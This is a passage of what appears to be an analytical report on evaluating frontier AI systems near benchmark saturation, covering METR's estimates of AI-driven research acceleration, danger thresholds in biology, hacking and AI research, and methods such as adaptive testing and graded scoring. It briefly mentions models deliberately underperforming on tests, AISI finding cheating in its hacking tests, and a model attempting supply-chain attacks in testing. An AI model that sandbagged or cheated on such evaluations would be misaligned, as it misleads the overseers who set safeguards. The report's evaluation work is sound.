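| AECI scores, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

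The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. The choice of analysis matters more at the low end, where one option almost eliminates the acceleration. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the recent scores, which determine the new slope, are the least certain.

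Including unreleased models strengthens the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace afterwards, could explain the results from public models alone. That explanation no longer works when Anthropic's internal models are included, and the estimated ratio rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

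The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. If the earlier slope was 15.5 points per year, the models would now be gaining about 25 points per year instead of 29. Some of the internal models also appear to be versions of models that Anthropic later released, with scores less than 2 points apart, so they add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

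METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI assistance.

In the comment on developers' separate trends, nostalgebraist suggested another cause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends each bend once, and each bend roughly doubled the developer's pace. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain OpenAI's bend in 2024, which most people attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's bend could be the same improvement arriving a year later. This would also help explain METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's models were already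 improving at the faster pace during much of the earlier period. However, Anthropic had released models that could reason at length before its bend, so this explanation works only if the scale of the training made the difference.

METR had evidence that might distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had left out. But readers have to trust its judgment on the causes, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

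METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace of improvement on other work is less certain.

The uncertainty matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The later AECI estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't establish whether the true figure is above or below 2.

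Future models should help separate the explanations. If Anthropic's bend was a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, the new pace should stay roughly constant, or fall once developers can no longer scale up that training so quickly. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the pace should rise again. Six new models over half a year, with the same 2-point scatter as before, would give the slope a standard error of about 5 points per year. That would be enough to detect a rise from 30 points per year to 45, but not to 35.

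## Can a saturated test show whether a danger threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is one of several capability thresholds that AI developers have adopted. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, for example in biology or hacking, at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Suppose that a threshold corresponds to an ability of T on the scale of some test. The question is then how likely it is that a system's ability, θ, exceeds T, given the system's answers. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

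odds(θ > T | answers) = odds(θ > T) × P(answers | θ > T)/P(answers | θ ≤ T).

The first term on the right is the odds before the test. The fraction compares how probable the answers are for a system above the threshold with how probable they are for one below it. Each probability is an average over the abilities that seemed plausible beforehand. If the fraction is close to 1, the test has hardly changed the odds.

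### Ruling out and ruling in

An evaluator has to show that the system is almost certainly below the threshold to rule a capability out, or almost certainly above it to rule the capability in.

On a test of 100 items with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, a system exactly at a threshold of 5 logits would pass 99.3% of items on average, so it would practically never score 60%. A score of 60% therefore rules the capability out, almost regardless of what the evaluator believed before.

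A high score on the same items can neither establish nor rule out that a system has crossed the threshold. A system at the threshold passes all 100 items 51% of the time, and a system one logit below it does so 16% of the time, so a perfect score is only about three times as likely from the stronger system. Showing that a system has the capability requires items with difficulty near or above the threshold, which weaker systems would usually fail.

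The UK AI Security Institute published a template in 2024 for "inability" arguments, its term for arguments that an AI system lacks a capability. Such an argument needs a test that measures an ability the dangerous task requires and that is graded correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions that the grader for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had marked some successful attempts as wrong.

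To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluator must also try everything a determined user would try. On one AI research task, which asks for faster code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools, below the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With experimental tools, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. AISI found that allowing AI agents more computation also changes their measured capability and how fast frontier capability seems to advance. A low score cannot rule out the ability if the system deliberately underperforms.

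### A score of 98%

Suppose a system scores 98% on the 100 items. Its estimated ability is ln(98/2), or 3.9 logits, with a standard error of 0.71. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2.5 to 5.3, so the system's ability could be at or above the threshold of 5.

| Failures out of 100 | Estimated ability (logits) | Chance that a system at the threshold fails at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |
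| 1 | 4.6 | 49% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.06% |

A third failure would rule out, at the 5% level, that the system has reached the threshold, but only if every item is sound. If one of the 100 items has a wrong answer key, a system at the threshold fails three or more items 14% of the time. An evaluator who overlooks the fault could therefore wrongly conclude that the system lacks the capability.

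With two failures, the answer depends heavily on what the evaluator believed before the test. If earlier evidence suggested an ability of about 3, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the test result lowers the probability that the system exceeds the threshold from 2.3% to 1.5%. If the earlier evidence suggested an ability of about 5 with the same uncertainty, the probability falls from 50% to 19%.

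Thirty items of difficulty 5 would show much more reliably whether a system has reached the threshold. At the threshold they provide 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.37 logits, compared with 1.2 logits for the 100 easy items alone. A system at the threshold would pass about 15 of the 30 hard items, and a system at 3.9 would pass 7 or 8. The weaker system would pass ten or fewer about 90% of the time, and the one at the threshold only 5% of the time.

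Even a good measurement of a system's ability is not enough to show whether it has crossed a threshold if nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose that both sets of items together give an ability estimate of 3.9 logits, with a standard error of 0.36. The probability that the system exceeds the threshold is about 0.1% if the threshold is known to be exactly 5, but 15% if its position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 logit around 5.

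Real thresholds are uncertain in this way because developers write them in words. One of Anthropic's biology thresholds concerns "significant help" with weapons far more destructive than past ones. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, many models already provide such help by making people generally more productive. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated versions of this threshold and the one for AI research. A model's status can therefore change when either the wording or the model changes.

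### Thresholds written as scores, baselines and rates

Some developers also set threshold scores for individual tests. These are easy to check, but how useful they are depends on where they lie on the curve relating ability to score. If the threshold is 99% on a 100-item test, a system with a true pass rate of 98% reaches it 40% of the time. Thresholds in the middle of the curve work better, although small differences in score can still put similar systems on opposite sides of them. For example, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on one long virology task as notable, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 while Mythos Preview scored 0.81.

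A test with an expert baseline can stop being able to rule out expert-level ability long before it saturates. Experts averaged 22% on a set of virology questions with images, while Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%. Both models were still far from the ceiling, but the test could no longer show that they were below expert level. If the experts had scored 99%, the test could hardly show that a model was far better than they were.

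Anthropic reduced this problem on a task that involved designing genetic sequences by setting two marks: the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the score of the best participant. Mythos Preview passed the first but not the second, so the task still provides some evidence about how far its ability extends.

According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a model can reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also reach the threshold if its pace of progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

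For the second route, Anthropic reasons that if progress in overall capability has not accelerated, AI can't be speeding it up much, so the threshold has not been crossed. If progress has accelerated, Anthropic would need to look for the cause. But saturated benchmarks can hide a real acceleration, and most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview. Slower growth in computing power or staff could also offset AI's contribution. The policy partly allows for this offset by comparing progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help, but nobody can observe that pace directly.

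### How large a safety margin has to be

A test result applies to one system on one date, with the tools available then. A developer who relies on it until the next test needs to allow for several things at once:

estimate + 1.64 × standard error + gain from better tools + growth before the next test < T.

In the example with 30 added hard items, the first two terms come to about 4.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 logits. If better tools could add 0.2 logits and successive models gain 0.1 logits a month, the result remains safe to rely on for three months. Repeating the easy test wouldn't reveal when the margin had run out, because the expected score rises by only 0.4 points when ability increases from 5 to 6 logits.

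The growth term is hard to forecast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that systems complete with 80% reliability, and later models exceeded even that projection. A developer who set a six-month margin at the older pace would have allowed for a 1.7-fold increase in task length. At the newer pace, task length would grow that much in three and a half months.

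A developer can also build a safety margin into the threshold. If AI begins to speed up its own development in a feedback loop, Anthropic intends its AI research threshold to apply early, before the acceleration becomes extreme. This makes the threshold safer but harder to assess, because the early acceleration may be no larger than the noise in the measurements.

### What replaced the saturated tests

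By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". The company wrote that the remaining methods involved more fundamental uncertainty, because trends are noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports are subjective.

In biology, Anthropic dropped the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated in 2025 and said they had played only a small part in its assessments. It relied mainly on experts, more than a dozen of whom worked with Mythos Preview on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the higher biology threshold plausibly crossed if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. None did, and the median rating was 2.

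That is fairly strong evidence by Anthropic's own criteria. If each expert had a one-in-three chance of giving a 4 to a model at the threshold, the chance that none of 12 independent experts would do so is less than 1%. The link between such ratings and the danger itself is weaker.

Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic's threshold for notable capability was an average below 1.8 critical errors. This trial can still measure improvement, but the groups had only 12 and 10 members.

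Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether its model had crossed the lower biology threshold, which concerns known weapons, and applied strong safeguards. A developer that does this relies on the safeguards working rather than on an exact answer.

Hacking tests saturated too. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about frontier models. Anthropic turned to tests on real software instead. In one, the model made 250 attempts to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defenses removed, into working attacks. It did far better than earlier models, but almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the results provide much less independent evidence than 250 unrelated attempts would.

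A high score can also leave it unclear whether a model has a capability. In September 2026, the model Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test, a simulated influence campaign, appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people.

AI research was the hardest case. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to show that models lacked skills they would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, scored above the marks for top human performance, so the tasks could no longer show that it was below the threshold. The company used a staff survey, the slope of its capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. It concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer,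 the executive in charge of the safety policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

In the survey, one of 18 participants considered Mythos Preview already a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the surrounding software. With so few answers, the share of all staff who would consider it a replacement already could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Even a much larger survey would measure only what staff believe about the model, and they could be wrong in the same way. Anthropic suspected that its staff would lower their estimates after discussing them, but it did not hold such a discussion this time.

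Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It thought doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. This estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which is harder to measure than a test score.

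### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier version of this kind of argument to conclude that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR examined the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

The staff survey was the main problem. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers, so showing that it can't replace them does not rule out the danger.

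METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is evidence only once people have used a model for some time, so it can't support a decision made before release.

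METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys and indicators that change earlier. Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview, and scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic later used much the same reasoning as before to assess Claude Opus 5, concluding that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold because it was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

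### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the hardest cyber range

OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold and had strengthened its safeguards accordingly. It later released the model as its first with a Critical rating. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. The perfect score gives only a lower bound on the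 model's ability. The newly discovered flaws are better evidence for the rating, because finding such flaws is part of what the threshold describes.

Harder tests could still measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* divides one set of challenges on real software and hardware into four levels.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
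| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI systems. The zero score on the elite challenges would be evidence against the Critical rating only if those challenges were no harder than the threshold requires, and the scores don't show that.

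AISI tests systems on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a system has to break into and move through. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and, according to AISI, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting steps separated the models that never finished, which would otherwise all have scored zero.

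On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer.

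The range went from impossible to saturated between two generations of OpenAI's models. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. Successes on 12 different networks would be stronger evidence about other networks, because these runs all tested a single item. Successful runs still differed in time and cost, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

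Because this range has real defenses and no planted route, success on it is much better evidence that a model has a capability than a perfect score on easy challenges. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models are at the Critical level. But the test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary users can get from them.

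Evaluators also have to check that successes are real before they conclude that a system has a capability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. Its reason, quoted by Zinner, was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

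A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check.

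Even perfect benchmarks would show faster progress late, because they measure finished models, and the research behind those models has already happened. A threshold based on expectations avoids this delay. In its first prospectus, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might recognize an acceleration only afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. It thinks the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations lean toward thinking it had not.

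But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic also redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts, so readers can't tell whether the company had strong evidence or acted early as a precaution.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, monitor both staff and AI systems for suspicious behavior, and improve its security and alignment tests. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

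### Ability on a test and harm in the world

The main objection to all these tests is that ability on a benchmark does not necessarily translate into real-world harm. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill and time to work undetected. Anthropic notes that its virology protocol would be difficult to carry out even if it were written perfectly, and that hands-on laboratory knowledge is hard to measure. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms.

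The objection is much stronger against claims that a system has a dangerous capability than against claims that it lacks one. If an attack requires a correct protocol and a system can't help anyone write one, later obstacles don't matter. But a system that can help removes only one of several obstacles. A test can't rule the capability out if attackers can skip the tested step or get help with it elsewhere, so evaluators need to show that the step is necessary and that the system's help would make the difference.

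Tests can also understate the danger. In tests that outside partners ran for Anthropic, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Attackers could spend more than the evaluators did, or combine a model's abilities with their own.

Evidence of actual harm would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would come too late to prevent that harm. A developer has to judge how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to adopt unnecessary safeguards. If missing it would be 20 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability that the system exceeds the threshold is above 1/21, or about 5%. After a score of 98% on the easy test, an evaluator who had expected an ability of about 5 puts that probability at 19% and should require the safeguards. One who had expected about 3 puts it at 1.5% and could do without them, at least until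 the next test.

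## How can evaluators learn more about systems near the ceiling?

A system that passes 98 of 100 equally difficult items has an estimated ability 3.9 logits above their difficulty, with a standard error of 0.71. Halving that error requires four times as much information. An evaluator could do this by adding about 300 items of the same difficulty, or 24 items whose difficulty matches the system's ability, because each matched item gives 0.25 units of information and each easy one gives 0.02.

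### Choosing items near the system's ability

Adaptive testing uses the answers so far to decide which item to give next. It needs a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known, and then runs as a loop:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the system's ability, such as the average for past systems.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would give at that ability, and give the system the most informative one.
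3. Update the estimate with the result and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

If all items discriminate equally, the most informative item is the one closest in difficulty to the current estimate of the system's ability. An adaptive test therefore gives a harder item after a pass and an easier one after a failure.

Hofmann and colleagues built a version called Fluid Benchmarking for language models. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points each during training. For comparison, they picked items at random and scored the models on them by either plain accuracy or estimated ability. The table shows the averages.

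| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance: fluctuation between training snapshots (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Saturation: correlation of results with training progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
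| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity came from estimating ability instead of accuracy. With 50 or more items, most of the drop in variance came from adaptive selection. Ability estimates from 500 random items were slightly noisier than plain accuracy.

The method also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model OLMo2-7B's accuracy did not clearly rise over the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept improving. On MMLU, a 100-item adaptive test contained 0.01 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.75 for a random test of the same length, probably because the method avoids items with low discrimination, which mislabeled items tend to have.

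Selecting items reduces the number needed, but it can't provide more information than the full item bank contains. For a system that scores 95% on Test C, whose difficulties are spread evenly, using only the hardest 25 items would shorten the test by three quarters and lose about a fifth of the information. On Test A, selection doesn't help because all items are equally difficult. HellaSwag still had items hard enough for OLMo2-7B, but that was never a frontier model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the models used for calibration solved an item, the fit effectively gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other unsolved item. A stronger new model will reach those items quickly, and the method can't tell which of them are harder.

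The savings also depend on good calibration. On SafetyBench, where calibration used only 19 models, adaptive selection ranked models less accurately than random selection did. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, adds that testing in rounds takes longer and gives models different items, which complicates comparisons. Evaluators can then no longer compare two systems item by item, which is a real loss near the ceiling.

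*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates a model's ability from the length of its written reasoning as well as the correctness of its answers. This method needed fewer items than ordinary item response theory to come close to the estimate from all items, which was treated as the truth. Reasoning length still varies when every answer is correct, so the method could help near the ceiling if the relation between length and ability also holds for new models.

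### Adding harder items

Evaluators need only a few hard items if those items have the right difficulty. The table shows how many items with a discrimination of 1 give a standard error of 0.5 logits.

| Distance between difficulty and ability (logits) | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 227 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 602 |

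Using items that are 1 logit too easy or too hard for a system hardly matters, but being off by 4 logits in either direction makes the test 14 times as long for the same precision. An evaluator who can predict the next system's ability to within 2 logits either way can spread 34 items evenly over that range and get a standard error of 0.5 or less wherever in it the system falls. That is about twice as many items as perfect placement would require.

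Predicting difficulty that well is the hard part, because an item that every existing system fails has no measured difficulty, only a lower bound. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) notes that school testers usually measure difficulty by trying new questions on test-takers, which is slow and costly. AI evaluators can run a trial in an afternoon, but the more capable systems they need to test don't exist yet. People's opinions about difficulty are a poor substitute. For example, AI systems found the "hard" hacking challenges easier than the "medium" ones.

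Evaluators can get around the shortage by using a weaker model as a fixed reference. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) certified 51 of 107 valid items using the small model Qwen3-14B. Few items suited stronger models, but some of those could challenge frontier systems. Using the smaller Qwen3-8B, it certified only 32, because that model could not run the hints or programs for the complex items. The reference model's ability therefore limits how hard the certified items can be.

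### Recording more than a pass or a failure

Some tests measure a quantity but record only whether the agent passed. For example, one task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query and compares the time with a limit, but doesn't record the time.

The amount of information lost by recording only pass or fail depends on the pass rate. Suppose a system's results on a task follow a bell curve of known width around its average. A pass/fail mark keeps 64% of the information about that average if the system passes half the time, 22% if it passes 95% of the time, and 7% if it passes 99% of the time. At 99%, one measured result gives about as much information as 14 pass/fail results.

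Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked for this loss in published runs from eight agent benchmarks. They sorted the agents on each benchmark into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores, which separate its top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Partial credit up to the median human's level did not separate them, but credit for the margin above that level restored all three tiers.

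Raising the passing score worked poorly on the same tasks. With the contest winner's score as the passing score, the top ten newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. Using six passing scores per task restored three tiers. Psychometricians have long used a similar approach for test items with graded answers.

Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity they measured. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes and failures. On a task that involved recovering a neural network, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference, although every run passed. On a portfolio-optimization task, Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two.

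Each model attempted each task three times, so these differences are better evidence about particular tasks than about the models overall. Across all 13 tasks, the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models tested, while pass/fail marks separated three.

To combine such quantities, Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score:

s = G × min(3, max(0, ln(J/J_base)/ln(J_ref/J_base))).

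J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is a strong reference result, such as an expert's. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. If the baseline is no speedup and the expert's code is twice as fast, a system with a fourfold speedup scores 2 and one with an eightfold speedup scores 3, the maximum. The logarithm follows from the requirements that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that the credit for two successive improvements equal the sum of the credits for each. The cap at 3 keeps a single task from dominating the total score. Without it, a task on which the expert had gained only 0.1% would have made up a third of the total on one benchmark.

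The cap is itself a ceiling, though only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reached it. The larger limitation is that many tasks have no such quantity. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Graded credit also did not help where pass/fail marks still worked. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it reduced the number of tiers from four to three.

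A worse solution may also score better on the measured quantity. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, reports each agent's average margin over a human reference alongside its pass rate. Some runs beat the human's final score but still fail, because passing requires meeting several conditions at once.

Faulty tests need a separate remedy. For the median agent on SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had originally passed. This share varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbors on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbors was therefore mostly noise both before and after the correction. The stricter tests did help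 identify the leaders, shrinking the top tier among the best 30 agents from 23 agents to five.

### Requiring success every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, rather than on harder items. One example asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model must answer all four variants correctly in each of four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the family.

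The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once in four tries. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The strict measure depends on how a model's errors are distributed, which the average score doesn't show. A model with 97% accuracy would pass 97% of families if it always failed the same 3%, but only 61% if its errors were scattered at random. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 97.8% accuracy on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. Random errors would have given about 70%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. Learning this takes at least four runs per question. The strict score also discards detail, since 15 correct answers out of 16 count the same as none.

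Reliability on easy questions may differ from the ability to solve hard ones. Under the Rasch model this can't happen, because a system that solves expert problems would almost never fail a question 8 logits easier. Real systems do fail easy questions, and they may not do so less often as they learn to solve harder problems. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, far fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the previous versions of these two models scored within about 2 points of each other on the ECI.

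Some of that gap may reflect poor visual perception rather than inconsistency. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image and that visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The selection of questions may also matter. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five older models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) had failed it, so questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong were more likely to be included. It is also unclear whether people would do better on the strict measure, since Faisal gives the human raters' single-attempt accuracy as 90.8%.

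The success rate that matters depends on the use. Someone who delegates work to an unsupervised agent needs it to succeed nearly every time. But a model that finds a working attack in one attempt out of ten may already be dangerous enough to cross a threshold for hacking ability.

### Publishing a score near the ceiling

Anyone who publishes a score of 98 out of 100 should give an interval with it. The Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. If the items are equally difficult, that puts the system's ability 2.6 to 5.2 logits above their difficulty.

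Readers also need each system's result on every item. With these results, they can compare two systems item by item, look for possible errors in the answer key, and re-estimate how difficult the items are when stronger systems arrive. Developers who want to keep questions out of training data can publish the results under item numbers and withhold the question text. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private.

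When evaluators report the items' estimated difficulties, they should also list the systems used to estimate them. The most useful figure is the number of items whose difficulty is near or above the ability of the system being tested. If there are none, the score is essentially a lower bound on that ability.

The estimated rate of faulty items matters as much as the interval. If a system passes 98 of 100 items and one of its two failures is due to a wrong key, correcting that key raises the ability estimate from 3.9 to 4.6 logits. The publisher should say how the auditors chose which items to check. On a large benchmark, even if a random sample of 100 items contains no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%.

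Dong and colleagues recommend reporting tiers instead of exact ranks, followed by the average graded score, and reporting cost separately. Six tied agents in the Terminal-Bench top ten differed more than sevenfold in how much text they processed per run. Evaluators also need to report the benchmark's version, the subset of tasks and the software that ran the model. In 57 announcements of flagship models from seven developers, only a third of the results on agent benchmarks used the same version, tasks and software as the results for the developer's previous flagship, so most could not show how much the new model had improved.
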